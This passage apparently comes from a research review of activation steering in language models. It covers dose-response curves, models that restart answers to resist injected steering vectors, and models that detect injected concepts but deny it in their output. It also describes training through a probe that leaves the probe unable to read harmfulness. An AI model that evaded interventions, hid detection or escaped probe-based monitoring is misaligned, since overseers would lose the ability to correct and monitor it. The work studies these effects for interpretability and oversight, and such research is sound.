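Braun looked for the causes in the text pairs used to compute the steering vectors. The texts in each pair differ only in the answer, and each vector is the average of the activation differences between paired texts. Behaviours whose pairs gave differences in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering worked in the wrong direction. This makes sense, because an average of widely scattered directions is unlikely to fit any one prompt well. The evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets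 in one model, so it doesn't show what happened to the vector in later layers.

Averaging over prompts can change the curve's shape, even when every prompt shifts in the predicted direction. Suppose each prompt's answer flips suddenly at its own intervention strength, and these strengths are spread evenly between 2 and 10. The share of flipped answers then rises in a straight line, although no single prompt responds that way. If most prompts flip near the middle of the range, the average curve is S-shaped. Ong and colleagues fitted each prompt separately, which avoids inferring how single prompts respond from an average.

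### Three patterns in a 35-billion-parameter agent

Most of these tests used small models and short answers. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The model acted as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap trained probes for five traits on the features of sparse autoencoders, converted them into steering vectors, and tested the vectors in 50 scenarios per condition.

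Strengthening the autonomy vector first increased and then decreased the number of tool calls other than requests for help. At a multiplier of 2, the average number of requests for help per scenario fell from 1.04 to 0.12, and the number of other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of 1.01 standard deviations. At a multiplier of 3, the increase was 1.04 standard deviations. Above 5, the model made no tool calls in any scenario. The deference vector produced a similar curve with a narrower useful range. When Yap added it only while the model read the prompt, other tool calls increased by 0.23 standard deviations at a multiplier of 1 and 0.80 at 2, but at 3 the model made no tool calls in 84 per cent of scenarios.

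At a multiplier of 2, the vector for eagerness to use tools had the opposite of its intended effect, raising the share of scenarios without any tool call from 38 to 58 per cent. At 3, the share fell to 26 per cent and the average number of calls was 4.26, compared with 1.34 without steering. Web searches made up 88 per cent of these calls. Yap calls this a phase transition, but most of the tests used only multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, so the data don't show how abruptly the effect reversed between 2 and 3.

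The vectors for persistence and risk only suppressed behaviour. With the risk vector, the model asked for help less often but didn't do anything instead, and in 70 per cent of scenarios it made no tool calls.

Broken output can be scored as success in these results, because one of Yap's measures counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks for help. A model that does nothing therefore gets a perfect score on that measure. Counting other tool calls as well makes such failures visible. But the coherence check was also rough, because it treated a scenario without tool calls as a failure even though a model can sometimes answer sensibly without tools. Yap didn't plot logits or downstream shifts against strength for these patterns, so the curves can't show whether later layers caused any of them.

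### Potency and maximum effect

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which depends on the dose needed for a given effect, from the largest effect it can have. The same distinction applies to steering. Suppose the effect follows

effect = E · α² / (α² + m²)

where E is the maximum effect and m is the midpoint, the strength that gives half of E. A lower midpoint means greater potency.

| Curve | Effect at α = 5 | Effect at α = 20 |
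|---|---|---|
| Original (E = 0.4, m = 10) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| More potent (E = 0.4, m = 5) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Larger maximum (E = 1, m = 10) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At α = 5, both changes multiply the effect by 2.5, so measuring at that strength alone can't distinguish them. If a later layer compensates by removing half of the vector at every strength, a strength of 10 has the effect that 5 would have without compensation, which doubles the midpoint but leaves the maximum unchanged.

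In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) used dose-response curves to find out why a vector made from chat prompts has a different effect when the same model works as an agent. The vectors induced or suppressed refusals. The table gives the fitted midpoints for the six cases that passed Pinto's checks.

| Model and effect | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
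| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.76 | 17.53 | −1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress | 17.88 | 12.38 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.01 | 20.64 | −37% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress | 17.05 | 6.19 | −64% |

In four cases, the agent needed a clearly lower strength than the chat model. Llama seemed to need a higher one, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Pinto excluded strengths above a validity limit. The small change in Qwen2.5-3B was within the margin of error.

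Earlier work compared the two settings by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at one strength. Pinto tested this ratio in five cases, and in each it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For inducing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.835 to 10.05. A researcher could therefore have reported that the agent setting strengthens or weakens steering, depending on the strength tested.

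Llama needed more strength as an agent than in chat, even though each unit of strength moved the residual stream about 19 per cent further in the agent. A weaker downstream shift therefore doesn't explain the difference. Pinto made this comparison in only three cases, at one strength in each, and in two of them the difference in shift was the opposite of what would explain the difference in strength needed.

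The fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings, within 0.012 in the first five cases. Pinto doesn't conclude that the maximum effects were equal, because a floor can hide a difference. Steering can't push the refusal rate below zero, whatever the starting rate. When Pinto suppressed refusals in OLMo-2-7B, the two curves ended at the same level, but the reduction steering could achieve differed by 0.178 between the settings. A ceiling causes the same problem for a behaviour that is already common. If the starting rate is 90 per cent, no vector can add more than 10 points.

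Pinto excluded a seventh case because incoherent text had produced a false result. With OLMo-2-7B acting as an agent, the response to steering toward refusal reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43. By then, the share of coherent answers had fallen from 23 to 1 per cent. The fitting program treated the drop as the main part of the curve and put the midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat, which made the agent seem to need more than twice the strength. When the midpoint was instead taken as the strength at which the response first crossed the halfway level, it was 3.6 units lower than in chat.

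### How strong is too strong?

Text can stay fluent while the model loses other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, at strengths from −2 to 2. Raj decided in advance to limit the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within each limit, then ran the final test on new questions without further adjustment.

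| Permitted loss of accuracy | Interventions that passed the final test |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

To pass, an intervention had to change the behaviour reliably and stay within the limit on all three benchmarks. The low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect Raj's strict requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the average change, stay within the limit. If steering changed whether the model was right on 3 per cent of 1,500 questions, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points, so an intervention that didn't really lower accuracy could easily fail. Some interventions that met the limits still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover.

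Limits on strength don't carry over easily between models, because the same α can be a tiny change in one residual stream and a huge one in another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. Pinto found that a similar correction helps but isn't enough. Dividing by the stream's length reduced the ratio of the largest chat midpoint to the smallest from 479 to 21.7. Without Gemma-3-12B, the corrected ratio was only 2.7.

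The models that Ong and colleagues tested also differed in how strongly they could be steered before their text broke down. After a correction for scale, this limit was 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Even a scaled strength can be ambiguous. Yap reports that the tool-use vector, at a multiplier of 3, was 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If "RMS norm" means the typical size of a single coordinate, the vector was about 28 per cent as long as the stream, because a stream with 2,048 coordinates is about 45 times as long as a typical coordinate. If it means the length of the whole stream, the vector was 12.8 times as long as the stream, and it is surprising that the model could still use its tools.

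### A worked curve

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards politeness at five strengths and measures four things at each. The direction d has length 1, and each unit along it at the last layer should raise the logit of a polite answer by 1 relative to a blunt one. The behaviour column shows polite answers as a share of all answers, including broken ones.

| Strength α | Downstream shift along d | Logit difference | Polite answers | Coherent answers |
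|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 0 | −4 | 2% | 99% |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 5% | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 12% | 98% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 48% | 96% |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 81% | 92% |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 41% | 42% |

As the vector gets stronger, the share of polite answers barely changes at first, then rises steeply, and finally falls by half. On its own, this column is consistent with later layers cancelling weak vectors, failing to cancel them somewhere between strengths 4 and 8, and overcorrecting at 16.

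The downstream shift is half of α at every strength, which rules out most of that explanation. Later layers reduced the shift by the same share each time, either by opposing the vector or by adding less politeness of their own. They did not absorb weak vectors completely, as a stable region would, or overcorrect strong ones. The result also rules out the frozen prediction, under which the shift would equal α.

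The logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of downstream shift, so nothing between the measured layer and the output weakened the vector further. This rules out saturation in the final normalisation. Behaviour changes slowly at first because raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 still leaves the blunt answer far ahead. To detect compensation, the researcher has to compare the slope of the logit line with the slope of 1 that the frozen prediction gives, because a straight line alone doesn't show it.

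The fall at α = 16 comes from a loss of coherence. Only 42 per cent of answers still make sense, and nearly all of those are polite, so the model hasn't switched to impolite answers. But the prompts that still get coherent answers may be unusual, so the share of polite answers among them may not hold for all prompts.

The behaviour column also rules out the possibility that later layers remove all of the vector on half of the prompts and none of it on the rest. The first two columns can't distinguish this from removing half of the vector on every prompt, because the average shift would be half of α and the average logit difference would be the same in both cases. But if half of the prompts kept none of the vector, they would stay at 2 per cent polite answers, and the overall share could not exceed about 51 per cent. The measured share at α = 12 is 81 per cent.

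## Can a model correct for an intervention as it writes, or learn to in further training?

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, the computation that predicts the next token from the text so far. A model can also compensate for an intervention in two other ways, and each of the three needs its own measurement. It can compensate over the course of an answer, because its input includes everything it has written so far. And if researchers train it further with the intervention in place, the updates can change its weights in ways that make up for the intervention.

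| Where the model compensates | What changes | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one forward pass | Activations in later layers | Give the model the same text with and without the intervention, and compare activations and logits |
| Across generated tokens | The text the model reads back | Let the model write freely, score successive parts of the answer, then give its text to the unaltered model |
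| In further training | The weights | At regular checkpoints, refit the probe and test the model with the intervention on and off |

Suppose a model is asked how to organise a closet, and a steering vector pulls its answer towards cooking, but the model returns to closets after 200 words. Comparing logits at the first token would miss the return. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on identical text would also miss it, because the text is fixed and neither model generates any of it. A single score for the whole answer would show only a moderate effect.

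When a model writes freely, the steered and unsteered runs soon differ in their text as well as in the vector. Let f(s, α) be any measurement after text s at strength α, let s_α be text written under steering, and let s₀ be ordinary text. The difference between the two runs is

f(s_α, α) − f(s₀, 0) = [f(s_α, α) − f(s_α, 0)] + [f(s_α, 0) − f(s₀, 0)]

The first bracket is the vector's effect with the text held fixed, and the second is the effect of the text that steering produced. To separate them, researchers have to run the unsteered model on the steered text.

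### Models that start again

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. At every generated token, they added the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the request. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100 for how well it answered the request and avoided the added topic. The researchers set each feature's strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 on average, compared with about 90 without steering.

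In one response, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, because the added feature represented body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with an irrelevant reference to a law of optics. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the feature was active throughout the response.

McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They count a response as a recovery if the model starts again and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8 per cent, so about half of the restarts helped. The other four models recovered in less than 1 per cent of responses. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features led to recovery in 3.6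 per cent of 278 responses, so the effect isn't limited to vectors made from autoencoder features.

The difference between models is harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest, but McKenzie and colleagues also steered it at an earlier layer, 41 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the others. They chose that layer partly because recovery was easier to see there. Steering earlier leaves more layers that can respond, and the models also differ in architecture and training, so the difference may not be due to size.

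Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, where the vector pulled answers off topic but left the text coherent. In a test of ten strengths, the recovery rate was highest, at 1.0 per cent, when the strength was slightly below the level at which first attempts scored 30. This peak was lower than 3.8 per cent because the test didn't adjust the strength to each feature. With about 226 responses at each strength, 1.0 per cent is only two responses, so the test is better evidence for the general shape of the curve than for the exact position of its peak.

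The measure misses cases where the model returns to the request without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but dropped it because the responses it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and only 3.3 from a human. The measure can also overstate recovery, because it counts any rise in the score, even if the last attempt is still poor. McKenzie and colleagues also excluded abstract features, which are harder for models to recognise as off-topic, so the rate may not apply to steering towards something like politeness.

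### Does the model react to the vector or to its own text?

A model could restart its answer because it detects the steering vector or because the answer so far is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered responses and had the unsteered model continue them.

The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of the corrections improved the answer. On the same prompts, the steered model corrected itself in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those corrections improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore cause restarts, raising the formula's restart rate from zero, and the vector seems to lower that rate.

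The steered figure only approximates f(s_α, α), because the steered model wrote its own text instead of continuing the same openings. McKenzie and colleagues had also picked prompts with long off-topic answers, which excluded prompts where the steered model corrected itself early. Continuing every opening with and without steering would give a fairer comparison. But neither problem changes the main result, that the model doesn't need to detect steering to start again.

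After returning to the topic, the model has to stay on it while the vector is still being applied at every token. The new on-topic text could itself help, since models tend to continue a text the way it has begun. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by comparing three kinds of steered text, using a simpler relevance score.

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
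| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic opening of matched length raised the score by 21.8 points, about half of the 45.8-point rise after a real restart. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may provide stronger context than ordinary on-topic text, or that it may activate some internal mechanism.

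Selection could also explain part of the gap. The test included the 447 episodes because the model had recovered in them, but it included both good and bad continuations of the supplied openings. Suppose half of the continuations after any on-topic opening score 50 and half score 10, for an average of 30. A researcher who keeps only successful recoveries will mostly collect the ones that score 50, even if the restart doesn't improve the scores. To avoid this, researchers could cut each response just after the restart, generate several new continuations under steering, and score them all.

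### Features that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that help cause restarts. They paired unsteered answers with either the right prompt or a wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two cases. They then set these features to zero during steering and, as a control, did the same with random features that had similar activity.

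| Features ablated | Responses with a restart | Responses that improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The selected features contribute to restarts, but ablating them left three quarters of the restarts in place. First attempts scored about the same with and without the ablation, so the ablation didn't reduce restarts by improving the original answers.

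The evidence on new prompts is weaker. On 20 prompts not used to choose the features, ablating all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent. Each condition had about 240 responses, so recoveries fell from twelve to nine.

These features don't form a simple detector of off-topic text either. About half of them were no more active on the mismatched answers than on the matched ones. On the new prompts, ablating the features that were more active on mismatched answers reduced recovery, and so did ablating those that were more active on matched answers. The features were selected without steering, so they may well respond to the text rather than to the vector. If so, ablating them should also reduce restarts when the unsteered model continues an off-topic opening.

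### Can a model detect that it is being steered?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts", added a vector for one of 50 words, and asked whether they detected a thought and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the word, and then name the word correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

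At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported a thought. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B a general push towards "yes" accounted for the apparent detection. But when Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested detection. That result is more relevant to spontaneous compensation, since nobody warns a model about steering in ordinary use.

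Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it may have little information about what was added. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75 per cent were "apple". It also named the right concept much less often if the steering stopped before it began to answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept mainly because steering makes them talk about it.

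Their controls also show that steering can easily produce false reports. At one layer and strength where detection seemed most convincing, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions doesn't explain the whole effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell steering apart from an unusual prompt. On some trials, they left the activations unchanged and instead told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injected thought. This could be because the only other answer available was "nothing", so the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt. Llama then did little better than guessing and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.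 The researchers conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides better evidence that the reports come from a real internal process. In Gemma3-27B, it traced them to features just after the injection site that become more active as the injection gets stronger. These features suppress later ones that make the model answer "no" by default. For 23 per cent of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection whether the researchers added or subtracted the difference between the two concepts' vectors. A single direction that promotes "yes" can't explain this, because reversing it would push the model towards "no". The circuit was absent before post-training, when the model reported injections about equally often with and without one.

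A model can also detect an injection internally but deny it in its output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied the injection, but applying the unembedding at intermediate layers revealed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 per cent. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can also be trained to detect injections reliably.

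### Is any of this deliberate compensation?

Deliberate compensation would require a model to detect the intervention and then use that information to reduce its effect. Researchers have evidence of detection in some models and of recovery in one, but no experiment here connects the two. The circuit in Gemma controls what the model reports, and could do so without weakening the vector. The signal that faded in Qwen was a sign of detection, and the injected concept may not have faded with it. In Llama-3.3-70B, recovery begins with a restart that the text can trigger without any steering.

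Lindsey also found that models have some control over their own activations. When Lindsey asked them to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying a sentence, the word's direction became more active. It was less active when they were told not to think about the word, but still above its usual level. Lindsey didn't test whether a model can suppress a concept that a researcher has added.

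Researchers could test whether a model can deliberately compensate for an intervention by injecting a vector, telling the model to ignore it, and measuring the downstream shift while keeping the rest of the text fixed. As a control, they could give the same instruction without the vector, since the instruction alone might change the activations. If the instruction reduced the shift from the vector, they could ablate the features involved in detection and see whether the full shift returned. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence of deliberate compensation than a model's statement that it had noticed something.

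### How training can restore a removed feature

Compensation during training doesn't require any detection. If a removed feature would help with the task, its absence leaves errors that the feature could correct, and gradient descent changes the weights to reduce those errors. Fel and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer linear model with the output

ŷ = wᵀPWx

The encoder W turns the input x into an activation, a fixed projection P removes the directions that contain an unwanted feature u, and the head w reads what remains. Let W_u be the part of the encoder that writes u. One step of gradient descent changes it by

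ΔW_u = −η · Pw · E[δu]

where η is the learning rate, δ is the prediction minus the target, and E is the average over examples. If u would help the model to predict the target, E[δu] isn't zero, and the encoder starts to write u along Pw. The projection doesn't remove that direction, and the head already reads it. If u wouldn't help, the average is zero and the encoder has no reason to restore it.

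For example, suppose the target is c + u, where c and u are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The encoder writes c into one coordinate and u into another, and the head adds them. A researcher deletes the second coordinate, so the prediction becomes c, the error δ is −u, and E[δu] is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first training step makes the encoder add 0.1u to the first coordinate. If the head stays fixed, each later step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after ten steps the first coordinate contains c + 0.65u.

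| | Just after the deletion | Ten steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | c | c + 0.65u |
| Old probe, reading the second coordinate | Fails | Fails |
| Refitted linear probe, R² for u | 0 | 0.30 |
| Prediction with the deletion switched off | c + u | c + 1.65u |

The old probe does not detect that u has returned, but the refitted one does. Switching the deletion off also reveals it, because the model then overuses u. No gradient passes through the deleted coordinate, so the encoder still writes u there as it did before, and the model now has two copies.

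The same logic applies to a steering vector that stays on during training. If the vector hurts performance on the task, training may adjust the weights to counteract it. The vector would then seem to have no effect while on, and the model would overshoot in the opposite direction when a researcher switched it off.

### Refitting the probe is not the same as refitting the projection

Researchers can follow a returning feature by training a new probe at regular checkpoints. This doesn't affect the model as long as the probe's score isn't used in training. However, updating the projection to remove the feature's new direction too changes what the model learns.

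Fel and colleagues showed this in a small network with a residual stream and nonlinear layers. When they updated the projection every 20 or more steps, the network had time to rebuild the feature in a linear form between updates, and a linear probe read it with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. When they updated it every 10 or fewer steps, the linear probe's R² stayed at or below 0.014, so the erasure appeared to work, but a nonlinear probe reached 0.99. The network had learned to store the feature as something close to a product with the other inputs, which a linear projection can't remove. It was still using the feature, since its accuracy just after a new erasure was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806, while a model without the feature could reach only 0.652. These figures come from a single training run, so the exact update interval at which the outcome changes is uncertain.

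Further training can also change how larger models represent a feature, so that the original probe detects it less well. Fel and colleagues trained language models to be less harmful, using a probe's estimate of harmfulness in the training objective. When gradients passed through the probe into the activations it read, its score for separating harmful from safe answers fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, where 0.5 is guessing. A refitted linear probe still scored 0.84 to 0.86. When the probe only supplied a reward for the generated text, and no gradient passed through it, the original probe also still scored 0.84 to 0.86.

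In the Mistral model, training through the probe lowered a measure of harmful answers from 0.70 to 0.16 at the checkpoint that Fel and colleagues selected. The model still represented harmfulness, but in a direction that the original probe no longer read well, so the probe's failure didn't mean that the unwanted behaviour had returned.

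## How should a check be run so that a mismatch can be trusted?

An effect that is smaller than predicted doesn't by itself show that later layers compensated. The intervention may have missed its target, the measurement may be faulty, or the altered activations may be so unusual that the model responds in ways it never does on ordinary text. A researcher can separate these explanations by working in a fixed order:

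1. Write down the predicted size and direction of the effect, the expected side effects, and a tolerance, which is how far a result can lie from the prediction and still count as a match. State whether the number is a frozen prediction, a first-order estimate or a natural comparison.
2. Confirm at the intervention site that the activations changed as planned.
3. Measure the downstream shift at several later layers.
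4. Measure behaviour on held-out prompts, which played no part in building or tuning the intervention.
5. Repeat the measurements at several strengths.
6. If a gap remains, freeze later components at their unaltered outputs to find out which of them cause it.

### Confirming the change and choosing its size

The simplest test of the software is to run the intervention at zero strength, which should reproduce the unaltered output exactly. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of steering models as they play simple games, reports no mismatches in 432 such comparisons. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the original answers came from a different software system, so the zero-strength run also measured how much switching systems changed the answers. After an erasure, step 2 also includes refitting the probe on the same tensor that the researcher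 changed.

The strength of an intervention should be set independently of its result. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) replaced one concept with another and set the strength to the amount of the new concept that a natural prompt about it contained. Another option, from Braun, is to use the typical length of the activation differences between paired texts, which varies little within a dataset and so indicates the size of a natural change. The steering vector is shorter than this because it averages differences that point in various directions. For example, two differences of length 10 at right angles have an average of length 7.1, so a multiplier of 1 can be weaker than a natural change.

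Held-out prompts should cover a range of starting preferences, because the model's preferences before an intervention limit what the intervention can do. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were most likely beforehand received 94.5 per cent of the added probability. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studied how models guess a drug's use from its name, divided 150 held-out questions into those where the model strongly preferred one answer, those where it strongly preferred the other, and those in between.

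### When activations leave their normal range

Besides compensation, the main alternative explanation for a mismatch is that the model responded to activations being pushed outside their normal range by the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that assigns an activation to class A if the outputs of its three neurons add up to more than zero. They subtracted the average class B activation from the average class A activation and added the resulting vector to two class B activations.

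| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations now count as class A, but the first does so only because of neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input. So although the intervention seems to have worked, the first result is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

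The same neuron can cause a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal. If the signal is 0.5, the first altered activation still counts as A. If it is 0.8, the activation counts as C, although a signal of 0.8 wouldn't produce C without the intervention. Testing only with a signal of 0.5 would have missed this, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

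Even copying values between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

Three numbers describe how far an intervention moved an activation: the norm ratio (the new length divided by the old), the cosine between the old and new activations, and the relative perturbation (the length of the change divided by the old length). Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, reported all three for a network that plans a short round trip through a set of points. The network isn't a language model, but the measures apply to any activations. At each step, they compared the network's preferred next point with its second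 choice. When they steered the representations of points two to five steps along the second choice's route, the network's preference moved towards that route.

| Strength | Norm ratio | Cosine | Relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 |

The main experiment used a strength of 5. A cosine of 0.968 sounds reassuring, but adding any vector a quarter as long as the activation, at right angles to it, gives about 0.970. The three numbers also overlap. For a single activation with norm ratio N, cosine c and relative perturbation r,

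r² = N² + 1 − 2Nc

so any two of them determine the third. (The averages in the table fit this only roughly.)

Askari and colleagues give no cut-off and no natural baseline, so these figures show how large the push was, but not whether the result was natural. A change of 25 per cent is more than twelve standard deviations if activations normally vary along the steered direction with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of their length, but it is unremarkable if the standard deviation is 20 per cent. Grant and colleagues provide a baseline in their own experiments by also measuring the distance between two sets of natural activations.

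Two interventions can look almost identical on all three simple measures and still disturb the model by different amounts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) took steering vectors and removed the directions to which the model's behaviour was most sensitive. The removed components made up only 1 to 5 per cent of a vector's squared length, and the trimmed vector had a cosine above 0.974 with the original. Yet the removed components caused a disproportionate share of the change in next-token probabilities.

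Grant and colleagues propose a test of whether the unnatural part of an activation matters. The researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the part v of the altered activation that lies off this surface. The researcher then adds v to many other activations x. If the output ψ never changes by more than a chosen tolerance ε,

max ‖ψ(x + v) − ψ(x)‖ ≤ ε

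the test classes v as harmless. This is more informative than distance alone, which did worse than guessing at finding the wrong-route successes that Liu and Chen planted. But it can miss a pathway that opens only in an untested context, or only when v combines with the rest of the intervention.

Changing the input avoids the problem. Askari and colleagues also shortened the steps along the second route by moving the points on the map, and the network's preference again shifted towards that route. Lengthening the steps, moving the points in random directions or moving a distant point made no meaningful difference. These results are better evidence that later points affect the network's choice than the three numbers are, although they don't show that the network reads those points along the steered direction.

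### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero strength | The software changed the output | Faults that appear only when the intervention is on |
| Random directions of equal size | Any push of that size would do | Whether a related direction would do as well |
| An unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction would do | Whether a closely related concept would do |
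| Unrelated questions | The model now favours one answer, such as "yes", everywhere | Side effects on other kinds of question |
| A second judge | The score reflects one judge's quirks | Errors that both judges share |
| Natural inputs that differ in the feature | The effect occurs only with artificial activations | Other differences between the inputs |

Random directions are the most common control, but a fairly weak one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows only that a steering vector works better than directions that have almost nothing in common with it.

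Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of random directions matters in *SteerCheck*. They steered Qwen3-14B away from flattering the user, which changed its preference between two answers by 4.23 logits on average over 128 questions. They compared the steering vector with 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The strictest kind is built the same way as the steering vector, but with the difference between the two texts in each pair randomly reversed before averaging.

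| Comparison directions | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the steering vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt with random reversals | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The steering vector passed the first two comparisons at the 1 per cent level but failed the third, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016. All four directions that beat it were similar to it, with cosines above 0.80, so this failure is weak evidence that the effect has nothing to do with flattery. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines along with the p-value.

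They also gave the directions equal side effects instead of equal lengths, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. For each direction, they adjusted the strength until

κ = average of KL(p ‖ p_steered)

lay between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. KL divergence measures how far the steered next-token probabilities are from the ordinary ones. When a researcher deletes a direction instead of adding one, the control should match how much the activations vary along it. Jiang did this by choosing random directions whose variance was within 20 per cent of the probe direction's, and deleting them had almost no effect.

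An unrelated concept is a harder test than a random direction because, like the target concept, it has a meaning that the model uses. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steered mixture-of-experts models by promoting the sub-networks associated with one concept, such as religion or money, and measured words associated with every concept. Steering raised a concept's own words most selectively for the concepts that were easiest to steer.

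In the Llama experiments on injected thoughts, asking unrelated questions revealed the general push towards "yes". *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* applied the same idea by including games in which steering along the incentive direction should have no effect.

A second judge is most useful if it is human. Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge of free-form answers with three human raters. Agreement was only 0.562, where 1 is perfect, and they didn't rely on the automatic judge. By the human ratings, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite better at correcting factual errors, but the result for Qwen didn't pass.

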